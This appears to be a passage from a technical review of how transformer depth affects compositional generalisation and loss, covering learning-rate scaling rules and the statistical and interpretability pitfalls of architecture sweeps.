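Models with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of compute. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models of about 400 million parameters with 16 to 70 layers. Processing a text of 4,096 tokens took about 3.0 trillion operations in the shallowest model and 4.4 trillion in the deepest. The compute needed to compare queries with keys grows with L × d, where L is the number of layers and d is the width. If the parameter count, roughly 12Ld², stays fixed, L × d rises as L increases.

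### Petty and colleagues' equal-parameter models

The best-known test of the composition claim is *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023). It compares models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. At each size, the researchers kept the width and the number of heads per layer constant and narrowed the FFN as they added layers. Every model trained on the same 131 billion tokens.

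They then fine-tuned the models on tasks whose test examples combine familiar parts in new ways. In COGS, a model translates sentences into a logical notation, and a word such as "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. In GeoQuery, the model turns questions about US geography into database queries. In a third task, it rewrites active sentences in the passive. The table gives some of the results for the 134-million-parameter models.

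| Layers | FFN width | Perplexity | COGS (%) | GeoQuery (%) | Passive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 33.6 | 19.4 | 72.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 17,000 | 22.3 | 65.5 | 81.4 | 29.9 |
| 4 | 8,193 | 19.4 | 71.1 | 78.2 | 59.3 |
| 6 | 5,121 | 18.7 | 74.3 | 80.0 | 49.4 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 18.1 | 73.0 | 82.9 | 87.1 |
| 32 | 128 | 19.2 | 75.7 | 78.9 | 94.8 |

Adding a second layer improved perplexity and COGS performance by far the most, and the other two model sizes showed the same pattern. Induction heads need two layers, so they may account for part of this improvement. Perplexity was lowest at about five layers in the smallest models, 12 in the middle size and 24 in the largest. As more layers were added, the FFN eventually became narrower than the residual stream, and performance got worse.

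On COGS, accuracy levelled off at four to six layers in all three model sizes, even though the sizes were very different. This is what one would expect if the task takes a fixed number of steps. But on a version of COGS with simpler output notation, accuracy levelled off at two to four layers, although the sentences involve the same combinations. The depth at which extra layers stop helping therefore depends partly on the output notation.

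The results on the passive task are too erratic to locate any threshold. The 374-million-parameter model scored 89.8% with four layers, 18.8% with six and 84.3% with eight, each in a single run.

Petty and colleagues also checked whether deeper models generalised better only because they were better language models. They fine-tuned the deeper models from earlier checkpoints, whose perplexity matched a shallower model's final perplexity. On COGS, the deeper 134-million-parameter models still did better, up to six layers. This supports the view that depth specifically helps composition, though there was again only one run per condition.

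The paper's strongest evidence against the composition claim comes from splitting the COGS test in two. Depth mainly helped models use a familiar word in a new role within a familiar structure. It hardly helped with new structures, where extra layers of composition should have helped most. Even the deepest of the largest models failed at these structures, which included relative clauses nested more deeply than in training.

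The experiment also changed the total amount of attention, although Petty and colleagues say that keeping attention identical in every layer rules out differences in attention capacity. Each layer adds eight heads, so the 134-million-parameter models range from eight heads to 256. The published model sizes are consistent with three weight matrices per FFN, as in gated designs, rather than the two in the paper's formula. On that assumption, attention's share of the layers' weights rises from 3% with one layer to 89% with 32. Part of the apparent benefit of depth could therefore come from having more attention. In the smallest models, the layers hold only about 8 million of the 41 million parameters, and nearly all the rest are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

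Finally, Petty and colleagues don't report their pretraining learning rate or mention tuning it for each depth. If they used the same rate for every model, it may have suited some depths better than others.

### The Depth Delusion

Fahim and Karim (2026) argue in *The Depth Delusion* that language models are already too deep. They trained 30 transformers with 17 million to 7 billion parameters and concluded that, beyond a critical depth, adding layers increases the loss even though it adds parameters. They attribute this to the training signal weakening as it passes back through the layers, so that the earliest ones learn little.

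Their most direct evidence is a series of models with a width of 512:

| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58 | 3.945 |
| 4 | 64 | 3.793 |
| 8 | 77 | 3.543 |
| 12 | 90 | 3.473 |
| 16 | 102 | 3.435 |
| 24 | 127 | 3.468 |
| 32 | 153 | 3.441 |

The case for a critical depth in this series depends on a rise in loss of 0.033 nats between 16 and 24 layers. At 32 layers, the loss falls back to within 0.006 nats of its value at 16. If excess depth caused the rise, the loss should be higher at 32 layers than at 24. With Fahim and Karim's fitted values, the penalty for excess depth should be about 0.012 nats at 24 layers and 0.022 at 32. The typical error of their fit across all 30 models is 0.113 nats, which is too large to detect these effects. A simpler reading is that the gains level off after about 16 layers and the 24-layer run came out slightly worse by chance.

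Fahim and Karim trained only one model at each depth, all with seed 42, and conclude that differences in loss come purely from architecture. But sharing a seed doesn't give a 16-layer and a 24-layer network equivalent starting points, since each still starts from a single random draw. It would take several seeds per depth to tell whether a difference of 0.033 nats is more than ordinary variation.

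All the models also used the same peak learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁴. Other rates were reported only for 16 layers, where the loss was 3.11 at 1 × 10⁻⁴, 3.05 at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.15 at 6 × 10⁻⁴. Doubling the rate or cutting it to a third can therefore change the loss by more than the supposed effect of depth. The main experiments used the rate that worked best at 16 layers, which was also the best depth in the width-512 series.

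The paper is inconsistent about the amount of training data. Its results table lists 6.4 billion tokens for every model in the series, but elsewhere the appendix describes token counts that scale with model size. If the table is right, the 24-layer model was trained on about 50 tokens per parameter and the 16-layer model on about 63. If token counts did scale with size, the 24-layer model was trained on a quarter more text than the 16-layer model. Its higher loss would then be more surprising, but the two runs would also have differed in length.

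It also isn't clear where the critical depth should be. Fahim and Karim define it by how far the training signal travels before it fades to about 37% of its strength. Their best-fitting formula for that distance, 2.06 × d^0.44, where d is the width, gives about 32 layers at a width of 512. They report 15 layers because they use a different formula, 2.43 × ln d, which fits their measurements much less well.

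The larger models are better evidence, because they have roughly equal parameter counts and the differences in loss are bigger. At 1 billion parameters, the loss was 2.821 with 24 layers, 2.839 with 48 and 2.978 with 80. At 7 billion, it was 2.298 with 32 layers and 2.417 with 64. These results suggest that very deep, narrow models do worse under this training recipe. They don't support the rule of thumb that depth should never exceed about 2.5 × ln d, where d is the model's width, because the best model at 3 billion parameters had 40 layers, about twice that limit.

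Each of these results also comes from one seed and one learning rate, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about the models' shapes. One table lists the deeper 7-billion-parameter model with a width of 2,816 and 6.38 billion parameters, while another lists it with a width of 2,896 and 7.08 billion parameters. Both tables list the same loss.

### Why one learning rate can favour one size

With Adam, the usual optimiser, each training step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. A unit with d inputs sums d contributions, and a training step tends to push them in the same direction. Its output therefore changes by about d times the learning rate, so the same rate has twice the effect in a network twice as wide. Depth has a similar effect, because every layer adds a change to the same residual stream. A learning rate that suits a small network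 can therefore be too high for a large one, and lowering it to suit the large network may leave the small one undertrained.

Researchers can tune the learning rate separately for each shape or use rules that keep the best rate roughly constant. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is such a rule for width. If the width grows fourfold, μP divides the learning rate of the weight matrices inside the layers by four. It also makes the initial weights smaller and scales down the model's output. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) uses μP to tune settings on a narrow network and transfer them to a wide one, but μP does not correct for depth.

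Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, tested an extension called CompleteP. It scales down what each attention or feed-forward block adds to the residual stream:

h_new = h + (L₀ / L)^α × F(h)

Here F is the block, L₀ is the depth of the small model used for tuning, and α is 1. Increasing the depth from two layers to eight divides each block's contribution by four. Earlier researchers favoured α = 0.5, which divides the contribution by two and also halves the learning rate.

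Dey and colleagues give a reason for preferring α = 1. Suppose a block multiplies its input by two weights in turn. When training changes both weights, the change in the output has three terms, one from each weight's change alone and one from the product of the two changes. With α = 0.5, the product term shrinks relative to the others as 1/√L, so very deep networks learn almost as if each block were linear in its weights. With α = 1, the relative sizes of the terms don't depend on depth.

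They then took the learning rate that was best for two layers and reused it in models with up to 128 layers. The loss kept improving as they added layers only when they used CompleteP. With the other rules, the best rate changed with depth, so the deeper models trained at the wrong rate. The choice of rate mattered less when they scaled the amount of data with model size and tuned the batch size and weight decay, but CompleteP still gave the lowest loss.

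*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) shows how much a badly chosen learning rate can distort a comparison. Its models grew in width and depth together. Without a depth rule, the best learning rate fell from 0.016 at eight layers to 0.008 at 24. Using 0.020 instead of the best rate raised the loss by 0.023 nats at eight layers and 0.098 at 20. Training both the eight- and 20-layer models at 0.020 would therefore have understated the benefit of the larger one by 0.075 nats, more than twice the rise in Fahim and Karim's series. These experiments used a different optimiser from Fahim and Karim's, so the numbers may not apply to that series.

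With a depth rule, the best rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016. The lowest losses were about the same with and without the rule, so thorough tuning at every depth can work as well as the rule.

### Depth comparisons with better-tuned training

Dey and colleagues repeated the equal-parameter comparison with CompleteP. For each model size, the table shows how much higher the loss was in the deepest model they trained than in the model with the best shape. The parameter counts exclude the token embedding tables. They trained the models of the two smaller sizes on 200 tokens per parameter and those of the largest size on 20.

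| Parameters | Best shape (layers × width) | Deepest shape | Extra loss with μP | Extra loss with CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 16 × 512 | 63 × 256 | 0.106 | 0.091 |
| 300 million | 24 × 1,024 | 125 × 448 | 0.086 | 0.054 |
| 1.5 billion | 32 × 1,984 | 179 × 832 | 0.084 | 0.044 |

At the largest size, CompleteP removes about half of the penalty for extreme depth. The best shape stays the same, but a much wider range of shapes performs nearly as well. The loss stays within 1% of the best down to a width-to-depth ratio of 39 with μP and 12 with CompleteP. By the 12Ld² parameter-count formula, these ratios correspond to about 44 and 96 layers.

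Depth alone probably doesn't explain Fahim and Karim's result at 7 billion parameters. Their deeper model's loss was 5% higher than the shallower model's, but its width-to-depth ratio was 44, which is in the range where Dey and colleagues found loss within 1% of the best, even with μP. This comparison is rough because the two studies used models of different sizes, and the best ratio rises with size.

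A broad optimum also helps reconcile studies that seem to disagree. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that a 36-layer model consistently outperformed a nine-layer one with the same compute and 1.01 billion parameters. By the same formula, the 36-layer model has about 42 dimensions per layer and the nine-layer model about 340. The nine-layer model is far shallower than the best shapes in Dey and colleagues' comparison, while the deepest models in *The Depth Delusion* are narrower for their depth than those shapes.

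Tuning the learning rate doesn't make depth helpful in standard transformers. In *DepthBench*, Wang and colleagues tried several rates for every shape and kept the best. With standard residual connections, the loss at 400 million parameters still rose steadily from 2.759 at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32. The best rate was the same for every shape, perhaps because the deeper models were also narrower and the two changes had opposite effects on the best rate. Models of different depths that all have width 512 would have no such offset.

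Two designs that give layers better access to earlier outputs changed this result. Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several streams that the network learns to mix. Full attention residuals let each layer take its own weighted mixture of all earlier outputs. Between 16 and 32 layers, the loss fell from 2.729 to 2.699 with hyper-connections and from 2.751 to 2.718 with full attention residuals. The loss kept falling up to 70 layers with both designs.

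The deeper models in this comparison had smaller token tables and therefore more weights in their layers. Models with 70 layers had 345 million layer weights, compared with 284 million for models with 16. In a second set of experiments, Wang and colleagues gave every model about 300 million layer weights, and the deeper models still did better. At 1.6 billion total parameters, full attention residuals still benefited from depth, but hyper-connections no longer clearly did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to hyper-connections' sensitivity to training settings. *Depth Memory* (2026) tested another design at that size and found that perplexity fell with every increase in depth.

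Wang and colleagues also repeated Csordás and colleagues' layer-skipping test on their 32-layer models, using only the last three quarters of the layers. With standard connections, skipping a layer strongly changed a later layer's contribution in about 1% of pairs. The share was 7% with hyper-connections and 16% with full attention residuals. Later layers are therefore underused at least partly because of how standard transformers connect their layers, so this underuse is weak evidence that language itself needs little composition.

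These newer comparisons measure loss and ordinary benchmarks, but a lower loss could come from refinement or composition. Wang and colleagues have released their checkpoints, so other researchers could fine-tune them on COGS. If the extra layers let models compose more steps, the deep models with the new connections should improve on sentences with new structures, where Petty and colleagues' deepest models failed.

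## Whether a matching sweep singles out one mechanism

Several of the sweeps above gave the results a circuit account had predicted. A match is stronger evidence for the account when the same result would have been unlikely if the account were wrong.

### Likelihood ratios and severe tests

The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = (chance of the result if the account is right) / (chance of the result if a rival is right)

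Multiplying the odds on the account before the experiment by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. The probabilities in these two illustrations are invented.

| Illustration | Chance if the account is right | Chance if a rival is right | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a match, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: returns diminish as layers are added | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 53% |
| B: performance jumps at exactly five layers | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 96% |

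Almost every account predicts diminishing returns, so observing them hardly helps to choose between accounts. About 27 independent results like A would give as much support as one result like B. Even if the account is right, the prediction in B is less likely to come true than the one in A, because training can go wrong. But if the account were false, it would be a strange coincidence for B's prediction to come true.

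In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) describes a related idea, the severe test. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and it would very likely have done worse if it were false. A false account would pass the test in A 80% of the time and the test in B only 2% of the time, so only the test in B is severe.

Mayo doesn't accept the likelihood ratio as a full measure of evidence, partly because it ignores how the experimenter arrived at the hypothesis. If someone trains networks with one to ten layers, sees a jump at six, and then devises an explanation that puts the threshold at six layers, the explanation will fit perfectly. The same procedure would have produced a perfect fit wherever the jump had occurred.

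The ratio also depends on which rivals the experimenter considers. In an example that Mayo discusses, seeing one white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that rival by an infinite ratio. But it does almost nothing to show that the figure is 90% rather than 30%. The regression experiments had the same problem. They favoured Newton's method heavily over plain gradient descent but hardly at all over GD++.

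The 0.02 in B must therefore be an average over all the rivals, including any nobody has thought of. If a tenth of the rivals, weighted by probability, predicted the same threshold as the account, the average would rise to about 0.07 and the ratio would fall to about 7.

No experiment can severely test a theory against every conceivable rival. Newton's theory of gravity passed two centuries of tests that general relativity would also have passed. We can more realistically ask which narrow claim an experiment tests severely. The smeared-key experiment, for example, severely tests the claim about what a one-layer network lacks, but not any claim about how a two-layer network supplies it.

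### What a failed prediction refutes

In B, a failed prediction only halves the odds on the account, since a correct account also fails half the time. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point in the early twentieth century. A hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that something in the combination is false, but not what. A prediction about network size depends on at least three assumptions besides the account itself:

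| Assumption | Result that its failure could explain | Follow-up run |
|---|---|---|
| Training finds the circuit | A network fails although it should be large enough | Train on easier examples first, train for longer with more seeds, or reward the account's intermediate results |
| The training settings suit every size | Large networks fail or do worse than small ones | Tune the learning rate separately for each size |
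| No other solution exists | A network succeeds although it should be too small | Use patching to find out what it does, then retrain on a task that blocks the shortcut |

Rewarding a network for producing the circuit's intermediate results is a particularly direct way to test whether it can implement the circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a training method of this kind for building the same program into models with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. If a network learns the circuit this way but not through ordinary training, it had enough capacity and ordinary training failed to find the circuit. Repeated failure even with this help casts serious doubt on the circuit explanation.

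Poor training can't explain a network that does better than predicted. If a three-layer network solves a task that was predicted to need five layers, the experimenter has to look inside the network to see how. It may use a shortcut that the explanation doesn't include, such as gathering the whole sequence at one position in the chained-lookup task.

Blaming an assumption is reasonable when separate evidence points to it, as it did when the crossing registered by Maitra and colleagues failed to appear. It becomes an excuse when no further result could count against it. For example, "Training would find the circuit eventually" is an excuse unless the experimenter says how much more training would settle the matter. Giving only disappointing runs a second chance is also a problem, because it gives a false account extra chances to match.

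Suppose the experimenter in B allows up to three retries with different settings and, for simplicity, each attempt is independent. A correct account now has a 94% chance of matching at least once, and a false one has an 8% chance, so the likelihood ratio for a match falls from 25 to 12. Failure becomes much more informative, because four failed attempts reduce the odds on the account by a factor of 15, whereas a single failure only halved them. With unlimited retries, even a false account will eventually match, so a match is no evidence for the account.

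Registering the retries in advance makes this calculation possible. Rubin (2025) argues that if a registered plan allows changes in response to the data, nobody can know how many changes would occur over many repetitions of the study. The test's false positive rate and severity are then also unknown.

### Many explanations of one network

Even the evidence from the original trained network may fit several explanations equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined feed-forward networks without attention that were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. In their first example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

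They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network that computed XOR correctly on their own, and found 85. They then assigned logic gates such as AND and OR to each circuit's neurons in every way that fitted the activations. This gave an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. An algorithm passed if changing a neuron's state affected the output exactly as changing the corresponding step would. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to neurons.

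As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

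XOR has only four possible inputs, so incompatible explanations have few chances to differ. The problem also occurs on larger tasks. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but they did not test transformers.

A size prediction can distinguish between competing explanations only if they require different sizes. Thousands of interpretations may all need two layers, in which case a depth sweep would support or count against all of them together.

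### Choosing between circuits when the mechanism is known

Researchers need a score to choose between candidate circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness, the usual score, is higher for the better circuit. To calculate faithfulness, researchers keep the signals inside a circuit, replace those outside it and measure how closely the output probabilities match the intact model's. The replacements can be signals from another prompt, averages over many prompts, or zeros.

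Ten of the 14 tasks came from InterpBench, a set of small transformers that other researchers trained to carry out specified computations, so the true mechanism is known. The other four used published circuits from ordinary trained language models. Geng and colleagues made alternatives to each circuit by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of its components, keeping its size the same. They also ran four automated methods for finding circuits.

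They then measured each circuit's performance on 100 new prompts, always with replacements from other prompts. For all but one task, performance was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. A misranking occurred when the circuit rated more faithful performed worse. The ranges below are across tasks for edited circuits and across the four methods for automated ones.

| Circuits compared | Misranked, signals from other prompts (%) | Misranked, zeros (%) |
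|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism and an edited version | 0–9.3 | 0–77.2 |
| Two edited versions, known-mechanism tasks | 0.7–16.3 | 8.4–70.2 |
| Two edited versions, language-model tasks | 4.4–7.8 | 18.6–53.4 |
| Two automated results, known-mechanism tasks | 2.5–16.2 | 5.7–51.9 |
| Two automated results, language-model tasks | 13.2–24.4 | 37.6–44.1 |

When the replacement signals came from other prompts, an edited circuit rarely scored higher on faithfulness than the known mechanism. When it did, it agreed with the model less often than the known mechanism did, by under half a percentage point on average. Using zeros as replacements gave much worse results. On one task, the edited circuit scored higher in 72% of comparisons, and in those cases it agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average.

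Geng and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the replacements, which give the remaining components unfamiliar inputs. They selected 100 misrankings that persisted on new prompts, and restoring some of the intact model's signals corrected 96 of them, again on new prompts. The search could try up to 50 restorations per case, so the result shows that unfamiliar inputs can cause misranking, but not what share of all misrankings they cause.

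Geng and colleagues also report that one automated method, EAP-IG, produced 25 to 30 different circuits for each task with a known mechanism. On all ten tasks, these circuits agreed with the model on average at least as often as the known mechanism did, so agreement couldn't single out the known mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce a model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses, so their misranking rates don't show how often researchers choose the wrong mechanism.

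### Whether an account needs to be unique

Some of these circuits may be the same mechanism described in different ways. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task in five Pythia models. They extracted 75 circuits using prompts made of rare, common or mixed tokens. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common tokens, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

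As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. Their tests detected the difference, so the earlier finding probably wasn't due to insensitive tests. Counting circuits can therefore greatly overstate the number of mechanisms. Part of the problem remains, because Méloux and colleagues also found different algorithms that fitted the same network.

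Two algorithms can both be valid descriptions of one computation. GD++, for example, counts as both gradient descent and approximate matrix inversion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts people already have and on what they want to use the explanation for. But differences in concepts and purposes can't reconcile accounts that predict different results for the same experiment.

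Researchers can rule out some explanations with more varied causal tests, such as the patching test suggested earlier for pointer doubling. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends richer interventions for this reason, and suggests reporting all the explanations that remain. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which, under standard methods, a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs. The equivalent check for a circuit method is to run it on a network with random weights, where it should find nothing.

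Causal tests also need limits on how an explanation may map onto the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such limits, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network under mild conditions. In their experiments, even randomly initialised networks gave nearly perfect scores. Requiring each step to correspond to a linear direction in the activations makes the test harder to pass, but assumes the network stores information linearly.

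An account can also be useful when others fit the same results. If all the remaining accounts imply that a network needs at least five layers, someone choosing its depth doesn't need to know which one is correct. It matters which one is correct when they predict different results under untested conditions, such as longer inputs.

### When retraining changes the mechanism

Another problem with an architecture ablation is that every network in the sweep is new and may solve the task differently from the network that researchers originally examined. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, found such differences even among networks of the same size. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to sort 16 different numbers, although one layer is enough to represent a solution.

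Of 100 seeds, 26 produced networks that relied on both attention layers. Removing the second layer reduced their accuracy to about zero, while the other networks worked perfectly without it. All 100 networks sorted lists of 16 numbers correctly, but only those that used both layers could sort much longer lists. Longer lists drawn from the same range contain more numbers that are close together, and the networks using one layer had trouble telling these apart. On a related task, finding the smallest number, the networks using one layer did better on long lists.

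Suppose a researcher had examined one of the sorting networks that used both layers and predicted that a one-layer network would fail. The prediction would probably be wrong, even though the researcher had described the original network correctly. The researcher would have mistaken what that network used for what the task requires. A researcher could make the same mistake with heads. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 20 one-layer networks with two heads, although one head of that size would have been enough for the task. Removing one head made every network lose most of its accuracy.

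Width also affected which mechanism the networks learned. Among those that learned to sort, the share using both layers fell from 100% at a width of 32 to 0% at a width of 80. A width sweep that measured only accuracy on lists of 16 would not have shown this change. A depth sweep might give different results at the two widths if the narrow networks need their second layer.

Small changes in the initial weights had just as strong an effect. Gatmiry and colleagues normally drew both layers' initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. When they raised it to 0.013 in the second layer, every network used both layers, but when they raised it to 0.012 in the first layer, none did. The networks in two sweeps that differ only in this setting could therefore use different mechanisms.

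Repeating the original causal tests on the retrained networks, with several seeds at each size, can check whether they use the predicted circuit. If the account is right, the smallest networks that succeed should contain that circuit, and networks just below the threshold should lack a particular step. This is why it was useful that Sanford and colleagues looked inside a network that failed at 16 hops. A network that succeeds without the circuit doesn't support the account, even if it succeeds at exactly the predicted depth.
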